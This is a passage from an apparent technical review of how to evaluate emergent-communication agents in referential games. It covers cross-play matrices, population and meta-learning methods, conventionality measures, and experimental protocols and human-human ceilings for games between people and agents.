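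speaker loss = average over the words of −log p(word | earlier words, image)

listener loss = −log p(target | description, candidates)

In the game, the speaker's loss multiplies the same kind of term by the reward r:

speaker loss = r × average over the words of −log p(word | earlier words, image)

The words are now the speaker's own instead of a person's. After a success (r = 1), training makes the message more likely. After a failure (r = −0.1), it makes the message less likely, but the push is only a tenth as strong. The listener can learn more from each round, because the program knows which image was the target and can correct it directly:

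listener loss = −r × log p(choice) − 0.8 × log p(target)

Both losses also have a small term that controls how varied the agents' choices are.

The meta-agents use the same game losses, but in a different way. They learn through model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that looks for weights from which a small adjustment is enough to do well on a new task. Here, each partner counts as a task. Let φ stand for the meta-listener's weights and J for its game loss. For each speaker in the buffer, the program takes one learning step on one batch of images:

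φ′ = φ − α∇J(φ; batch 1)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The program then measures J(φ′; batch 2), the loss of the adjusted weights on other images, adds this up over all the speakers, and changes the original φ to lower the total. The meta-listener is therefore judged on how well it understands each speaker after adjusting slightly to that speaker, rather than straight away. The last round of supervised training before the tests fits this scheme because it adjusts the meta-agents to one more kind of partner, the people who wrote the descriptions.

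### Which parts of the method matter

Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and compared accuracy in games between agents. Accuracy fell when new agents trained with a random member of the buffer instead of a meta-agent, and fell further when the meta-agents were reset before each round. Replacing the separate supervised updates with a penalty for moving away from a captioning model made little difference, so keeping the agents close to English seems to matter more than how the method does it.

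They also scored the speakers' captions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human reference. Supervised training alone scored 24.2, L2C 25.4 and the growing population 29.3. A static population with some agents periodically reset to their supervised starting point scored 28.4, but one of its captions reads "A group of people with roller skates road car road car", so a good BLEU score does not guarantee readable English.

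In a further experiment with only 2,000 human descriptions, agents that learned from reward alone had the highest accuracy with each other, above the growing population, although their BLEU score was close to zero. A designer who chose a method by self-play accuracy would therefore have picked the only agents that had learned no English.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-play discourages arbitrary conventions instead of preparing an agent for many of them. Its weakness is that the designer has to list in advance which actions are interchangeable. Bullard and colleagues' method, quasi-equivalence discovery (QED), finds these actions automatically.

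In their game, a robot signals by moving to a place on a grid, and longer journeys use more energy. The five possible targets follow a Zipf distribution, so the second most common target comes up half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common target comes up 44% of the time. The robot has 17 possible messages. One uses the least energy, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with every message in a group using the same amount.

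In ordinary joint training, a pair that minimizes energy will use the lowest-energy message for the most common target and assign the four next-lowest-energy messages to the other four targets. Those four messages use the same amount of energy, so each pair assigns them in its own way. Two agents from different pairs agree about the most common target but agree about each of the others only one time in four. Their expected accuracy is 0.44 + 0.56 × 1/4 = 0.58. Bullard and colleagues measured 0.57 in cross-play when they kept only the best tenth of their jointly trained pairs.

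QED works in rounds:

1. Train several pairs separately.
2. For every two pairs, look for a relabelling of messages that turns one pair's behaviour into the other's. If a relabelling fits well enough, treat the messages it swaps as interchangeable.
3. Train new pairs with other-play, which randomly swaps interchangeable messages during training.
4. Stop if the new pairs do as well with strangers as with their own partners. Otherwise, look for more relabellings.

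Because of the swaps, agents gain nothing by giving different meanings to two messages that use the same amount of energy. They can only distinguish targets by the amount of energy, so they give each target its own level, with lower levels for more common targets. This uses more energy than the private codes, but any agent trained in the same way will understand it. Accuracy was 0.93 in both self-play and cross-play.

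QED needs messages that differ in cost and targets that differ in frequency. When targets differed in frequency but messages were free, cross-play accuracy was only 0.27. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a card game with neither difference, in which other-play leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. Its solution is to let agents see what their partner is attending to, so they can settle on the same choice during the game.

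None of this makes a message meaningful to a person who has not worked through the same game. For example, someone who sees the robot stop three squares away has no obvious reason to think this means the third most common target.

### Sketches and large populations

A drawing is more promising because it can look like its target. In Kim's experiments, a sender draws a sketch of 20 straight lines and a receiver picks one of ten images. In two of the three datasets, the sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens, so copying exact details doesn't help.

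Kim trains several groups of N agents separately, stopping when the agents within a group understand each other well enough. Zero-shot mutual intelligibility (ZMI) is the cross-play accuracy between groups, meaning the probability that a receiver from one group picks the target when the sender is from another. The overall ZMI is the average over all such sender-receiver pairs. With 16 groups, there are 16 × 15 = 240 combinations of sending and receiving group. Each direction counts separately because a group can be easy for others to understand but worse at understanding them.

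| Images | Agents per group | Accuracy inside groups | ZMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.229 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 256 | 0.95 | 0.898 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.157 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64 | 0.60 | 0.460 |

Chance accuracy is 0.10. A group with one agent consists of a sender and a receiver that train only with each other, and agents from other groups could barely interpret its sketches. ZMI was 94% of the way from chance to within-group accuracy for digits with 256 agents per group, and 72% of the way for photographs with 64 agents per group. Larger networks did not produce a comparable improvement.

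The total training needed grew only in proportion to N, even though the number of possible pairs in a group grows with the square of N. If agents had been learning a separate code for each partner, it should have grown faster. Variety among both senders and receivers also mattered. Groups with many senders and one receiver, or one sender and many receivers, improved much more slowly, probably because everyone could adapt to the single agent on the other side.

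Kim suggests that large groups rely on resemblance because it is the one thing all their members can use. The sketches did become more similar to reference sketches made only to look like the target, and agents with more similar sketches did better with strangers (dissimilarity and ZMI had correlations from −0.50 to −0.74). However, these correlations combine agents from groups of different sizes, so part of the relationship may come from group size affecting both.

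Kim found that even in the largest groups, the sketches were highly abstract to the human eye, so they still aren't a language for people. A sketch that resembles a seven to the networks can be quite different from anything a person would recognise as one.

### One shared code or many private ones

Agents in a population can all communicate accurately without sharing a language. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of population in a game with ten photographs of faces and 100 possible symbols. In one kind, every agent both spoke and listened, using the same internal representations for both. In the other, half the agents only spoke and half only listened.

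They measured conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents would send the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. For example, if three of five speakers send symbol A and two send symbol B, 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs agree, and conventionality is 40%.

Both populations trained until they succeeded in 95% of rounds. Conventionality was 74% among the two-way agents but only 16% among the one-way speakers. Each one-way speaker had its own code, and the listeners had learned all of the codes. Training the one-way population took about 20 million interactions, compared with 500,000 for the two-way agents.

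A listener can learn several codes at once if the speakers use different symbols, because the symbols then don't clash. Results with different vocabulary sizes support this explanation. With only 10 symbols, the one-way speakers had to reuse the same ones, and conventionality was about 80%, although there were too few symbols to play the game well. With 500 symbols, their conventionality dropped to 6%. For two-way agents, conventionality stayed above 81% with any vocabulary of 35 symbols or more.

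When agents both speak and listen, what they learn as listeners also shapes how they speak, which pushes them toward a shared language. Toquebiau and colleagues strengthened this effect by training listeners to imitate the symbol they had just heard. In another dataset, with two objects per scene, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all reached a conventionality of 91 to 92%. Newcomers also learned a shared language faster. A new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to learn a population's language without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 with the strongest imitation.

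This matters for the method of Gupta and colleagues, in which agents either speak or listen and the meta-listener is explicitly trained to adjust to each speaker. The meta-listener could succeed with every speaker in the buffer because they all use something close to English, or because it has learned to follow each one's habits. The human descriptions push towards English, but only a test with a speaker from outside the population can show which explanation is right.

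A shared code isn't enough either, because even a code that a thousand agents share is still arbitrary to anyone outside the population.

### Building and reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix shows how well agents perform with partners they did not train with. Gupta and colleagues ran their whole method five times with different seeds. Each run produced a meta-speaker and a meta-listener, and they tested all 25 speaker-listener pairs on the same images. They did the same for L2C.

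Both methods did best when the speaker and listener came from the same run. With the growing population, accuracy barely dropped when they came from different runs. L2C agents did well with their own partners, but their results with others varied widely. The meta-agents in both methods train with many partners, so having many partners is not enough to prevent private conventions, and how those partners are produced also matters.

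The pattern inside a matrix can be more informative than its averages. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the game has ten candidates, so chance accuracy is 10%.

| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Listener 4 | Listener 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker 1** | 82% | 78% | 45% | 43% | 47% |
| **Speaker 2** | 77% | 81% | 44% | 46% | 42% |
| **Speaker 3** | 46% | 43% | 83% | 79% | 45% |
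| **Speaker 4** | 44% | 45% | 78% | 82% | 48% |
| **Speaker 5** | 31% | 32% | 35% | 32% | 62% |

The mean accuracy is 78% on the diagonal, where agents play with their own partners, and 49% across the other 20 cells. Scores in those 20 cells vary widely. Agents from runs 1 and 2 do almost as well with each other as with their own partners, and so do agents from runs 3 and 4, so these four runs seem to have produced two dialects. Listeners 1 to 4 each score lowest with speaker 5, and speaker 5's score with its own listener is the lowest on the diagonal. Listener 5 does about as well with speakers from other runs as the other listeners do outside their dialect, so the problem in run 5 is mainly the speaker.

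A referential game needs a separate score for each direction, because averaging the two would hide the difference between speaker 5 and listener 5. Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of two runs as the average score over the two ways of pairing them, which suits a game where both players do similar things.

Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to form clusters, so a small sample of runs can easily miss one. They ran each variant of their program eight times, and in one variant three runs were clearly weaker than the rest. Those three are involved in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal cells, which is enough to make the whole method look bad.

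Each run appears in many cells, so treating the 20 cells as independent measurements makes the average look more certain than it is. Wolski and colleagues used each run in only one pairing when they calculated their margins of error. Five runs allow only two such pairings, so a five-by-five matrix can show a large difference between methods but can't measure it precisely.

Leaving out runs that failed to learn the game is reasonable, because their low scores are weak evidence about conventions. Wolski and colleagues dropped half of their 22 variants for this reason. But selection can greatly change the result. In the robot game, keeping the best tenth of jointly trained pairs raised cross-play accuracy from 0.24 to 0.57. An evaluator should set the exclusion threshold using self-play scores before looking at cross-play, and report how many runs it excluded.

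### Why cross-play cannot replace people

Agents that were not trained together can still share habits that people don't have. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) found this with two ready-made systems, one that writes captions and one that picks the image matching a caption. The ten candidate images were nearly identical frames from the same video, and the captioning system saw only the target.

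| Captions written by | Person picks the image | Network picks the image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 16.3% |
| Network | 12.8% | 50.0% |

People given the network's captions scored barely above the chance level of 10%. The two networks scored 50% because Dessì and colleagues built this test set so that the image picker would get exactly half right. On the full set of 1,872 images, the image picker scored 27.9% with the network's captions and 17.4% with human ones. The higher score with the network's captions is still remarkable, since the people who wrote captions had seen the distractors and described what set the target apart.

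The network's captions look like vague English. One frame from a home video got "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it". Yet the wording usually changed between neighbouring frames, and the image picker chose the right frame 48.7% of the time even when the only distractors were the two closest frames (chance is 33.3%). Dessì and colleagues could not explain how. Both systems process images with CLIP, a widely used network that links pictures and text, so the captions may reflect details that CLIP encodes and people ignore. The study covers only one pair of systems and one dataset, both several years old, but it shows that separately trained agents can reach high accuracy with captions that are almost useless to people.

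Cross-play between seeds is especially prone to this problem. Gupta and colleagues' five runs shared an architecture, the same 5,000 descriptions and the same pretrained image network. In one of their examples, the photo shows a bear walking into a road, and the speaker wrote "A black dog crossing the road with cars". A listener that uses the same image network might also take the bear for a dog and choose the right photo, whereas a person would look for a photo of a dog.

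A stricter screen would pair agents that differ in training captions, architecture and image network as well as seed. It should also include a listener that learned only from human captions and was not used to train the agents. Agents that rely on shared habits are less likely to pass such a test, though models trained on similar collections of images and text could still have some habits in common.

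A low cross-play score is more conclusive than a high one. A capable speaker and listener that both use English as people do should understand each other. If they don't, at least one of them has a problem that people would probably notice too. The matrix helps show which one, and the designer can fix it before paying anyone to play.

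## Running the games with human partners

An agent that passes these screens can move on to games with people, where the meaning of its score depends on the protocol. A careless protocol can lower the score because people write differently to a machine, or raise it because they have had time to learn the agent's habits.

Gupta and colleagues ran their games with 45 undergraduate and graduate students, who played both roles with different partners. In the photograph game, each agent speaker captioned all 1,000 test images, and people tried to pick each image out of ten candidates. Each agent listener received 400 captions written by people. They also ran a text game, in which the target is an English sentence, the message is in German and the listener chooses among ten English sentences. For that game they used 100 messages in each role.

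The growing population came first in both roles and both games. Gupta and colleagues published the scores only as bar charts, and their text does not rank the other methods. If accuracy is around 70%, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 2 points with 1,000 games each, 3 points with 400 and 6.5 points with 100. A lead of 5 points would therefore be convincing for the speakers in the photograph game but not for either role in the text game. The true standard errors are slightly larger, because answers from the same student are not independent.

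### Test the agent as speaker and as listener

A study that tests only one role can draw the wrong conclusion about why a pair improved. One example is GuessWhich, the game in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017). An agent called ALICE has a secret photograph. A person sees a short machine-written caption of it and a pool of similar photographs, and asks ALICE nine questions. The person then clicks on photographs, best guess first, until they find the right one. ALICE is the speaker and the person is the listener, though this listener can ask questions.

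One version of ALICE had learned to imitate human answers. The other had also trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) with a questioner bot. In earlier tests on about 10,000 images, this extra training had improved the two bots' average ranking of the secret image from roughly 1,000th to roughly 500th. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to know whether it would help people too. For each version, 28 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played ten games each, for 560 games in all.

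People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the supervised version and 7.19 with the reinforcement-trained one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.44), and people rated the two versions about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. The table also includes results for questioner bots on the same task. Lower numbers are better.

| Questioner | ALICE, supervised | ALICE, with reinforcement learning |
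|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Most of the bot pair's improvement came from the questioner, which a person replaced in the human games. The questioner's own extra training reduced the number of guesses it needed by 0.6 to 0.9, whereas ALICE's reduced it by 0.3 at most. The table therefore suggests a simpler explanation for the results with people than Chattopadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that progress between agents does not seem to predict progress with people. There were also too few human games to detect an effect as small as ALICE's. Their margins of error allow anything from an improvement of about 0.4 guesses to a loss of about 1.1.

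The missing experiment, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest as future work, pairs the questioner bot with a person who answers. To decide which agent to test with people, an evaluator can first test old and new versions of both agents in every combination. If the score changes mainly when one agent is replaced, that is the one to choose.

Reinforcement learning did not clearly help later questioners, even when they played with bots. Testoni and Bernardi (2021), in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, compared two versions of a newer questioner on a pool of 2,000 images. On average, the target ranked ahead of 95.2% of the pool after supervised training and 94.9% after reinforcement learning was added, a difference of about six places.

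Evaluators also have to decide whether players keep their roles, as in the basket game of Zeng and colleagues, or alternate, as in the tangram game of Jones and colleagues. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) identifies this as one difference between the two studies, which reached conflicting conclusions. Alternating gives more data per person, but an agent that has just listened to someone can copy their style when it speaks, so its partner is no longer unfamiliar. Randomising who speaks first makes this easy to check, because any such effect will make agents that listened first more accurate in their first turn as speakers. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each student different partners for the two roles.

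### Replay recorded messages where possible

In a game with one message per round, the two players don't have to be online at the same time. Gupta and colleagues collected the agents' captions first and showed them to people afterwards. Replaying messages also lets several listeners receive exactly the same ones. Otherwise, one listener may look better only because it got clearer messages.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, tested agents with human messages in a card game called hint-guess. Each player has five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see both hands. The hinter learns which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. The guesser then picks a card, and both players win if it matches the target's number and letter.

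A hand can contain identical cards, so chance accuracy is higher than one in five. A random guess picks the target with probability 1/5. If it picks another card, that card matches the target with probability 1/9, so chance is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/9 = 0.29. Ma and colleagues put chance at 0.28.

In one of the games people played, the target was 2B. The guesser held 1B, two copies of 2C and two of 2B. The hinter held 1C, 1B, 3B, 2C and 1A, but no 2B. Showing 1B or 2C would have been a mistake, because the guesser also held those cards and would probably have picked them. The best hint was 3B. It shares its letter with both 1B and 2B, but the guesser could work out that a hinter who meant 1B would have shown 1B.

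Ma and colleagues trained agents with several network designs and no human data. The baseline is an ordinary network that takes in all the visible cards and has a separate output for each possible move. Nothing in this design connects the move "show 2B" with a 2B in the other hand. The feature-based design evaluates one possible move at a time. It takes in the number and letter of the card to be played along with the visible cards, and an attention component compares them all with each other. It outputs the expected reward for playing that card, and the agent plays the card with the highest value.

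Including the features of each move is not enough. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), a revised version of the paper, adds two designs that receive the same features but process moves and visible cards with different weights. Both stayed at about chance in cross-play. The revised paper suggests that the feature-based design works because it uses the same weights for moves and cards.

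The feature-based agents fell into two clusters, one that hints with the card most similar to the target and one that hints with the least similar card. The second strategy works well between agents that share it, but a person would find it baffling.

| Guesser | Self-play | Cross-play | With human hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Feature-based, similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
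| Feature-based, dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 | not tested |
| Person | – | – | 0.75 |

The cross-play scores for the two clusters are averages within each cluster. Across all feature-based agents, cross-play was only 0.37, because agents from different clusters almost always fail when paired.

For the last column, ten university students each wrote hints for 15 random games, 150 in total. Each student then played as guesser using another student's 15 hints. Ma and colleagues also gave the 150 hints to randomly chosen agents from the baseline and from the similar-cards cluster. Nobody received feedback, so the students could not learn from earlier rounds.

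The feature-based agents did about as well as people, since the difference of 0.02 is well within the margins of error (0.05 and 0.04). They also chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, compared with 40.7% for the baseline. If the agents' successes were unrelated to people's, the two would agree in at most 0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 64% of games, so the same hints must often have worked for both or misled both.

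Students found the target less than half the time with hints from some of their fellow students, and more than 90% of the time with hints from others. With ten students, a different sample could easily have moved the scores by several points. But the human guessers and both kinds of agent worked from the same hints, so the design would not have favoured any of them if the hinters were unusually good or bad.

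Ma and colleagues tested only the cluster that looked human-like, so 0.77 is not the score to expect from a feature-based agent picked at random. They also tested the agents only as guessers, so they measured A(h,a) but not A(a,h).

Live play is necessary when a player's next message depends on the partner's reply, as in GuessWhich. It takes more engineering, because the server has to keep a queue of workers and pair each one with an agent. It can also restrict the agent. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode so that it would answer at a conversational pace. An evaluator who restricts an agent this way should run some agent-agent games with both the faster and the slower setting. If accuracy is clearly higher with the slower setting, part of the gap between human-agent and human-human accuracy may come from using the faster one.

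### Hide who the partner is

People may describe things differently, or try less hard, if they think they're playing with a machine. Gupta and colleagues told their students that a partner could be a person or an agent, but didn't say which. Ma and colleagues told the hinters to assume that the guesser was an ordinary person and did not mention agents.

Hiding that a partner is an AI is much harder in a live game. Jones and colleagues used the neutral word "partner" in their instructions and added a random wait before games with GPT-5 to suggest that the system was looking for another player. Even so, when asked at the end, 83% of participants who played with GPT-5 believed their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who played with a person.

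Partners seem to have recognised the AI mainly by its style. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write short descriptions based on analogies, like "leaping dancer", and 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with only 12% under the original instructions. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, so recognising the AI can't have been the only reason for the gap.

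The error shows up in how people write. In the first experiment, participants sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, but this is hard to interpret because people may write more when a partner keeps misunderstanding them. Comparing participants who guessed "AI" with those who guessed "human" has a similar problem, because a partner who fails often is more likely to be taken for a machine. It would be more reliable to tell participants at random that their partner is a person or an AI, regardless of the truth, and compare the two groups. This would deceive some participants, so it needs approval from an ethics board and an explanation to participants afterwards.

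Replaying stored messages removes some of the clues to whether the speaker is a human or an agent. The listener can't tell how long a caption took to write, but may still recognise an agent's style.

### Keep people from learning one agent's habits

A person who plays with the same agent for long enough may learn that the agent uses "onion" to mean cat. Their accuracy would rise even though the agent still can't communicate with a stranger. Gupta and colleagues therefore never gave a student two consecutive games with the same agent.

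This rule helps, but it doesn't make every game like a first meeting. With 1,000 games for each agent speaker and 45 students, each student would have played about 22 games with each speaker if the work was evenly divided. That may be enough for a student to notice a strange use of a common word, especially if students find out after each round whether they were right. Withholding feedback, as Ma and colleagues did, is probably a stronger safeguard than changing partners, because a person who reads "onion" and picks a picture of an onion then never learns that the answer was a cat.

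Players of GuessWhich always got feedback, because they kept clicking until they found the right image. Earlier work had shown that people get better at predicting an AI's answers as they become familiar with it, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each person to ten games to reduce what they call knowledge leak. A strict limit requires more participants, but it keeps a few workers from supplying most of the data.

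An evaluator can check for learning by numbering each participant's games with a given agent and plotting accuracy against game number. A flat line suggests that people did not adapt. If the line rises, accuracy in the first few games is the best estimate of accuracy with a stranger. The order of the images has to be random, because easy images late in the session could also make the line rise.

People can also learn the images. If several agents caption the same 1,000 photographs, a listener who sees a photograph twice may remember what the target was the first time. Suppose there are five agents. The evaluator can divide the images into five sets of 200 and the listeners into five groups:

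| | Images 1–200 | 201–400 | 401–600 | 601–800 | 801–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
| Group 2 | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Agent A |
| Group 3 | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E | Agent A | Agent B |
| Group 4 | Agent D | Agent E | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| Group 5 | Agent E | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |

Every listener plays with every agent but never has the same target twice. Across all listeners, every agent is still tested on every image. The rounds should be in random order so that the agents are mixed, and the distractors should come from the same set of 200 images as the target.

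### Give people and agents the same information

A human speaker who sees the distractors has an advantage over an agent that sees only the target, because the human can mention exactly the details that set the target apart. This advantage would be visible in the human messages and would make the agent look worse than it is. Gupta and colleagues showed both human speakers and agents only the target.

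Some advantages of human pairs are less obvious. Ma and colleagues told their students that each player would see the cards in a different order. Without this warning, a hinter might show their second card to point to the guesser's second card. Two people could easily understand this, but the agents could not, because their training also shuffled the cards.

Gupta and colleagues' agents also had a vocabulary of 100 words, while the instructions asked human speakers for the caption that best described the image, without limiting their vocabulary. An agent listener can't use words it doesn't know. Comparing its accuracy on human captions with different numbers of unknown words would show how much this matters. If the agent is accurate on captions with no unknown words and poor on the rest, its errors come from its small vocabulary rather than a private code.

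Researchers usually turn the instructions written for people into a prompt for the language model. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same text as people, plus directions for formatting its answers. Zeng and colleagues also spelled out norms that people follow without being told, such as being concise and taking turns. Both choices are defensible, but the extra advice makes the model a better partner, so the score reflects the model together with that prompt.

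Giving people information can also help them too much. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021), people received a partial dictionary before interpreting signals that agents had invented. The agents played with small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each signal was a point on a plane, and random noise moved it slightly before the listener received it. Mistaking one animal for another still earned 0.75 of the full reward, while mistaking an animal for a vehicle earned nothing. The agents therefore had a reason to place signals for animals near each other and signals for vehicles near each other.

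Tucker and colleagues then aligned the signals with English. They recorded which point a speaker used most often for each kind of image, and labelled eight of the ten points with the English names, leaving out one animal and one vehicle. Participants saw the map with its eight labels and one unlabelled point, along with a photograph of the missing animal and one of the missing vehicle. They chose the photograph that the unlabelled point referred to, so chance was 50%.

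People were right 70% of the time on average across five trained models, and 66% of the time with a similar map made from BERT, a language model trained on human text. The agents' maps were therefore at least as easy to read. Tucker and colleagues describe this as the first time people have understood new signals from agents. But participants only had to judge whether the point was closer to the animals or the vehicles. The test doesn't show that they could tell a cat from a dog, and they would have had little information without the eight labels. It measures whether a code has an arrangement that people can follow, rather than whether a stranger understands the code.

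The same study also tested agents as listeners, using replayed human descriptions. Tucker and colleagues trained the agents to link signals to English using 100 examples, then collected 1,257 descriptions from 51 people and converted them into signals. The agents chose the right photograph 70% of the time for kinds of image they had seen in training, and 56% for new kinds. However, each description came from a random image of the same kind as the target. This gave the agents too little information, since a description of a small white dog might accompany a photograph of a large brown one. Tucker and colleagues note that this probably made the human descriptions seem less useful than they are. A replayed message should always be paired with the image it describes.

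### Fix the exclusion rules and the number of games first

Some participants click at random, lose their connection or leave halfway. An evaluator who decides whom to exclude after seeing the scores can easily favour one agent without meaning to. Jones and colleagues registered their research questions in advance. Their rules excluded anyone whose messages averaged under 10 characters or whose responses averaged under 5 seconds, though nobody met either condition. Neither rule depends on accuracy, because removing the least accurate players would raise every score.

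In Tucker and colleagues' study, a late decision about whether to exclude one model affected the significance of the result. People's accuracy with the five models was 49%, 76%, 70%, 79% and 74%. Tucker and colleagues found that the first model had never reached a high reward in training and had failed to separate animals from vehicles. With all five models, the advantage over the BERT map was not quite significant (p = 0.073). Without the failed model, average accuracy was 75% and the advantage was clearly significant (p < 0.0001). As with a cross-play matrix, a threshold set in advance would have removed any doubt about leaving the model out. Tucker and colleagues did the next best thing by reporting both results.

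Dropouts are more common than careless players, and exclusion rules cannot recover the missing data. Jones and colleagues lost 59 of their 168 participants, often because one player had disconnected. Of the people who started GuessWhich, 23% did not finish all ten games, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues discarded their data. If people who struggle with an agent are more likely to leave, the remaining games make the agent look better than it is.

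In a live game, dropouts also affect human pairs more than mixed ones. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving, a mixed pair finishes 80% of the time, but a human pair finishes only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The human pairs that remain are probably more patient than average, which could raise their accuracy. The evaluator should report completion rates for each kind of pair and check whether people who later left had lower accuracy in the first few rounds. Replayed games mostly avoid this problem, since each person can finish alone.

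Payment affects both effort and dropouts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues paid $5 for ten games and a bonus of up to $3 for good guesses. They kept the bonus smaller than the basic payment because a wrong answer from ALICE could make even a careful player lose. Tucker and colleagues paid 3 cents per choice, or about $1.84 an hour at the average speed, which gives people a reason to rush. They removed answers with extreme completion times, but a few very easy rounds would check effort more directly. If someone can't match "a red bus" to the only bus among ten photographs, their other answers are unlikely to be informative. The easy rounds should be the same for everyone, and the evaluator should decide in advance how many errors to allow.

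Experimenters also need to fix the number of games before play begins. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that the averages for the two versions of ALICE moved closer together as more data came in. They stopped once 28 people had finished with each version. A team that checked the results daily and stopped at the first significant difference might have reported an effect that would have disappeared with more games.

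## Measuring human-human accuracy and calculating the gap

Human-human accuracy is the ceiling because two people share a language, so their mistakes can't come from a private code. They come from the images, the rules and human carelessness, which also affect games with an agent.

Human accuracy depends on how similar the images are. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (2025) reports results from a game in which one player describes one of three colour patches and the other picks it out. People were right 97.0% of the time when the three colours were far apart, 89.7% when only one distractor was close to the target, and 83.3% when all three colours were close. An agent that scores 83% in every condition would be 14 points below people when the colours are far apart, but about level with them when all three are close. The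 overall human score of 90.0% doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator should report human accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.

Human-human accuracy can also be fairly stable across laboratories. Human pairs in the tangram game of Jones and colleagues were right 81% of the time when they saw each figure for the first time. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports 77 to 80% for an older collection of games with twelve tangrams. A team that measures 60% with similar figures should check its instructions and interface before attributing the low score to the players.

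### Why the ceiling is not a limit

A(h,h) is the accuracy that ordinary speakers achieve with ordinary listeners, and a better speaker could achieve higher accuracy with the same listeners. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with speakers that could send only human-written captions. On the difficult set, people were right 81% of the time with a random caption and 93% of the time with one picked by a reranker. The 12-point gain therefore came entirely from the choice of caption.

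However, the reranker did no better than people at the same job. It had access to the distractor, and human speakers who also saw the distractor reached 97% when choosing from the same captions.

In a later experiment, an agent's captions helped people pick out a target image better than human captions did. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, started with a captioner trained on web images and their alt text, the short descriptions stored with pictures on web pages. They then trained it to write captions that helped a fixed network pick the target out of 100 images. To test the captions, they showed people one caption with a set of ten similar images. They used 500 sets, with three captions for each.

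| Caption | People choose the right image |
|---|---|
| Original alt text, written by people | 42.8% |
| Captioner before finetuning | 36.2% |
| Captioner after finetuning | 47.6% |

The finetuned captioner's 4.8-point lead over the human captions is uncertain. With 500 answers for each kind of caption, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, assuming the answers are independent. There is much stronger evidence for its 11.4-point improvement over the original captioner.

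The human captions were also a poor basis for a ceiling on accuracy, because they weren't written for this game. One was "digital art selected for the #", for an image that the finetuned captioner described as "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". In *Communication breakdown*, where the human writers had seen the distractors, people did far better with human captions than with a network's.

More recently, in the basket game of Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2's descriptions did slightly better than human ones in the first round, but they used about twice as many words. GPT-5.2 may have been a better speaker or just a wordier one, and the human speakers might have done as well if asked for more detail.

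In Wright and Suhr's study, by contrast, none of the nine machine speakers came within 6 points of the human descriptions, although some used five to seven times as many words. Half of the test sets came from RefCOCO, a collection of descriptions that people wrote while playing a referential game.

Agents have therefore outperformed people mainly where the human speakers had less information, a different purpose or less to say. A negative ceiling gap is a reason to check how the human messages were produced before concluding that the agent communicates better than people. The ceiling is best understood as a reference point, the accuracy that a particular group of people achieved under particular instructions.

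### What the human speaker knows

The instructions and the speaker's view of the images can change the ceiling, human-human accuracy, by more than most changes to an agent would change its own accuracy. Lazaridou and colleagues measured A(h,h) under two conditions. When speakers could not see the distractor, they had to send a random caption of the target, and their listeners were right 81% of the time on the difficult set and 92% on the easy set. When speakers could see the distractor, they chose a caption that distinguished the target from it, and accuracy rose to 97% on the difficult set and 100% on the easy set.

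Some of the agents in the same study could see the distractor too, and others could not. The table compares each agent with both ceilings and gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Speaker | Sees the distractor | Accuracy with people | Gap to 97% | Gap to 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning, no KL term | no | 62% | 35 | 19 |
| Greedy captioner | no | 78% | 19 | 3 |
| PoE reranker, unregularised | yes | 81% | 16 | 0 |
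| Noisy-channel reranker | yes | 86% | 11 | −5 |

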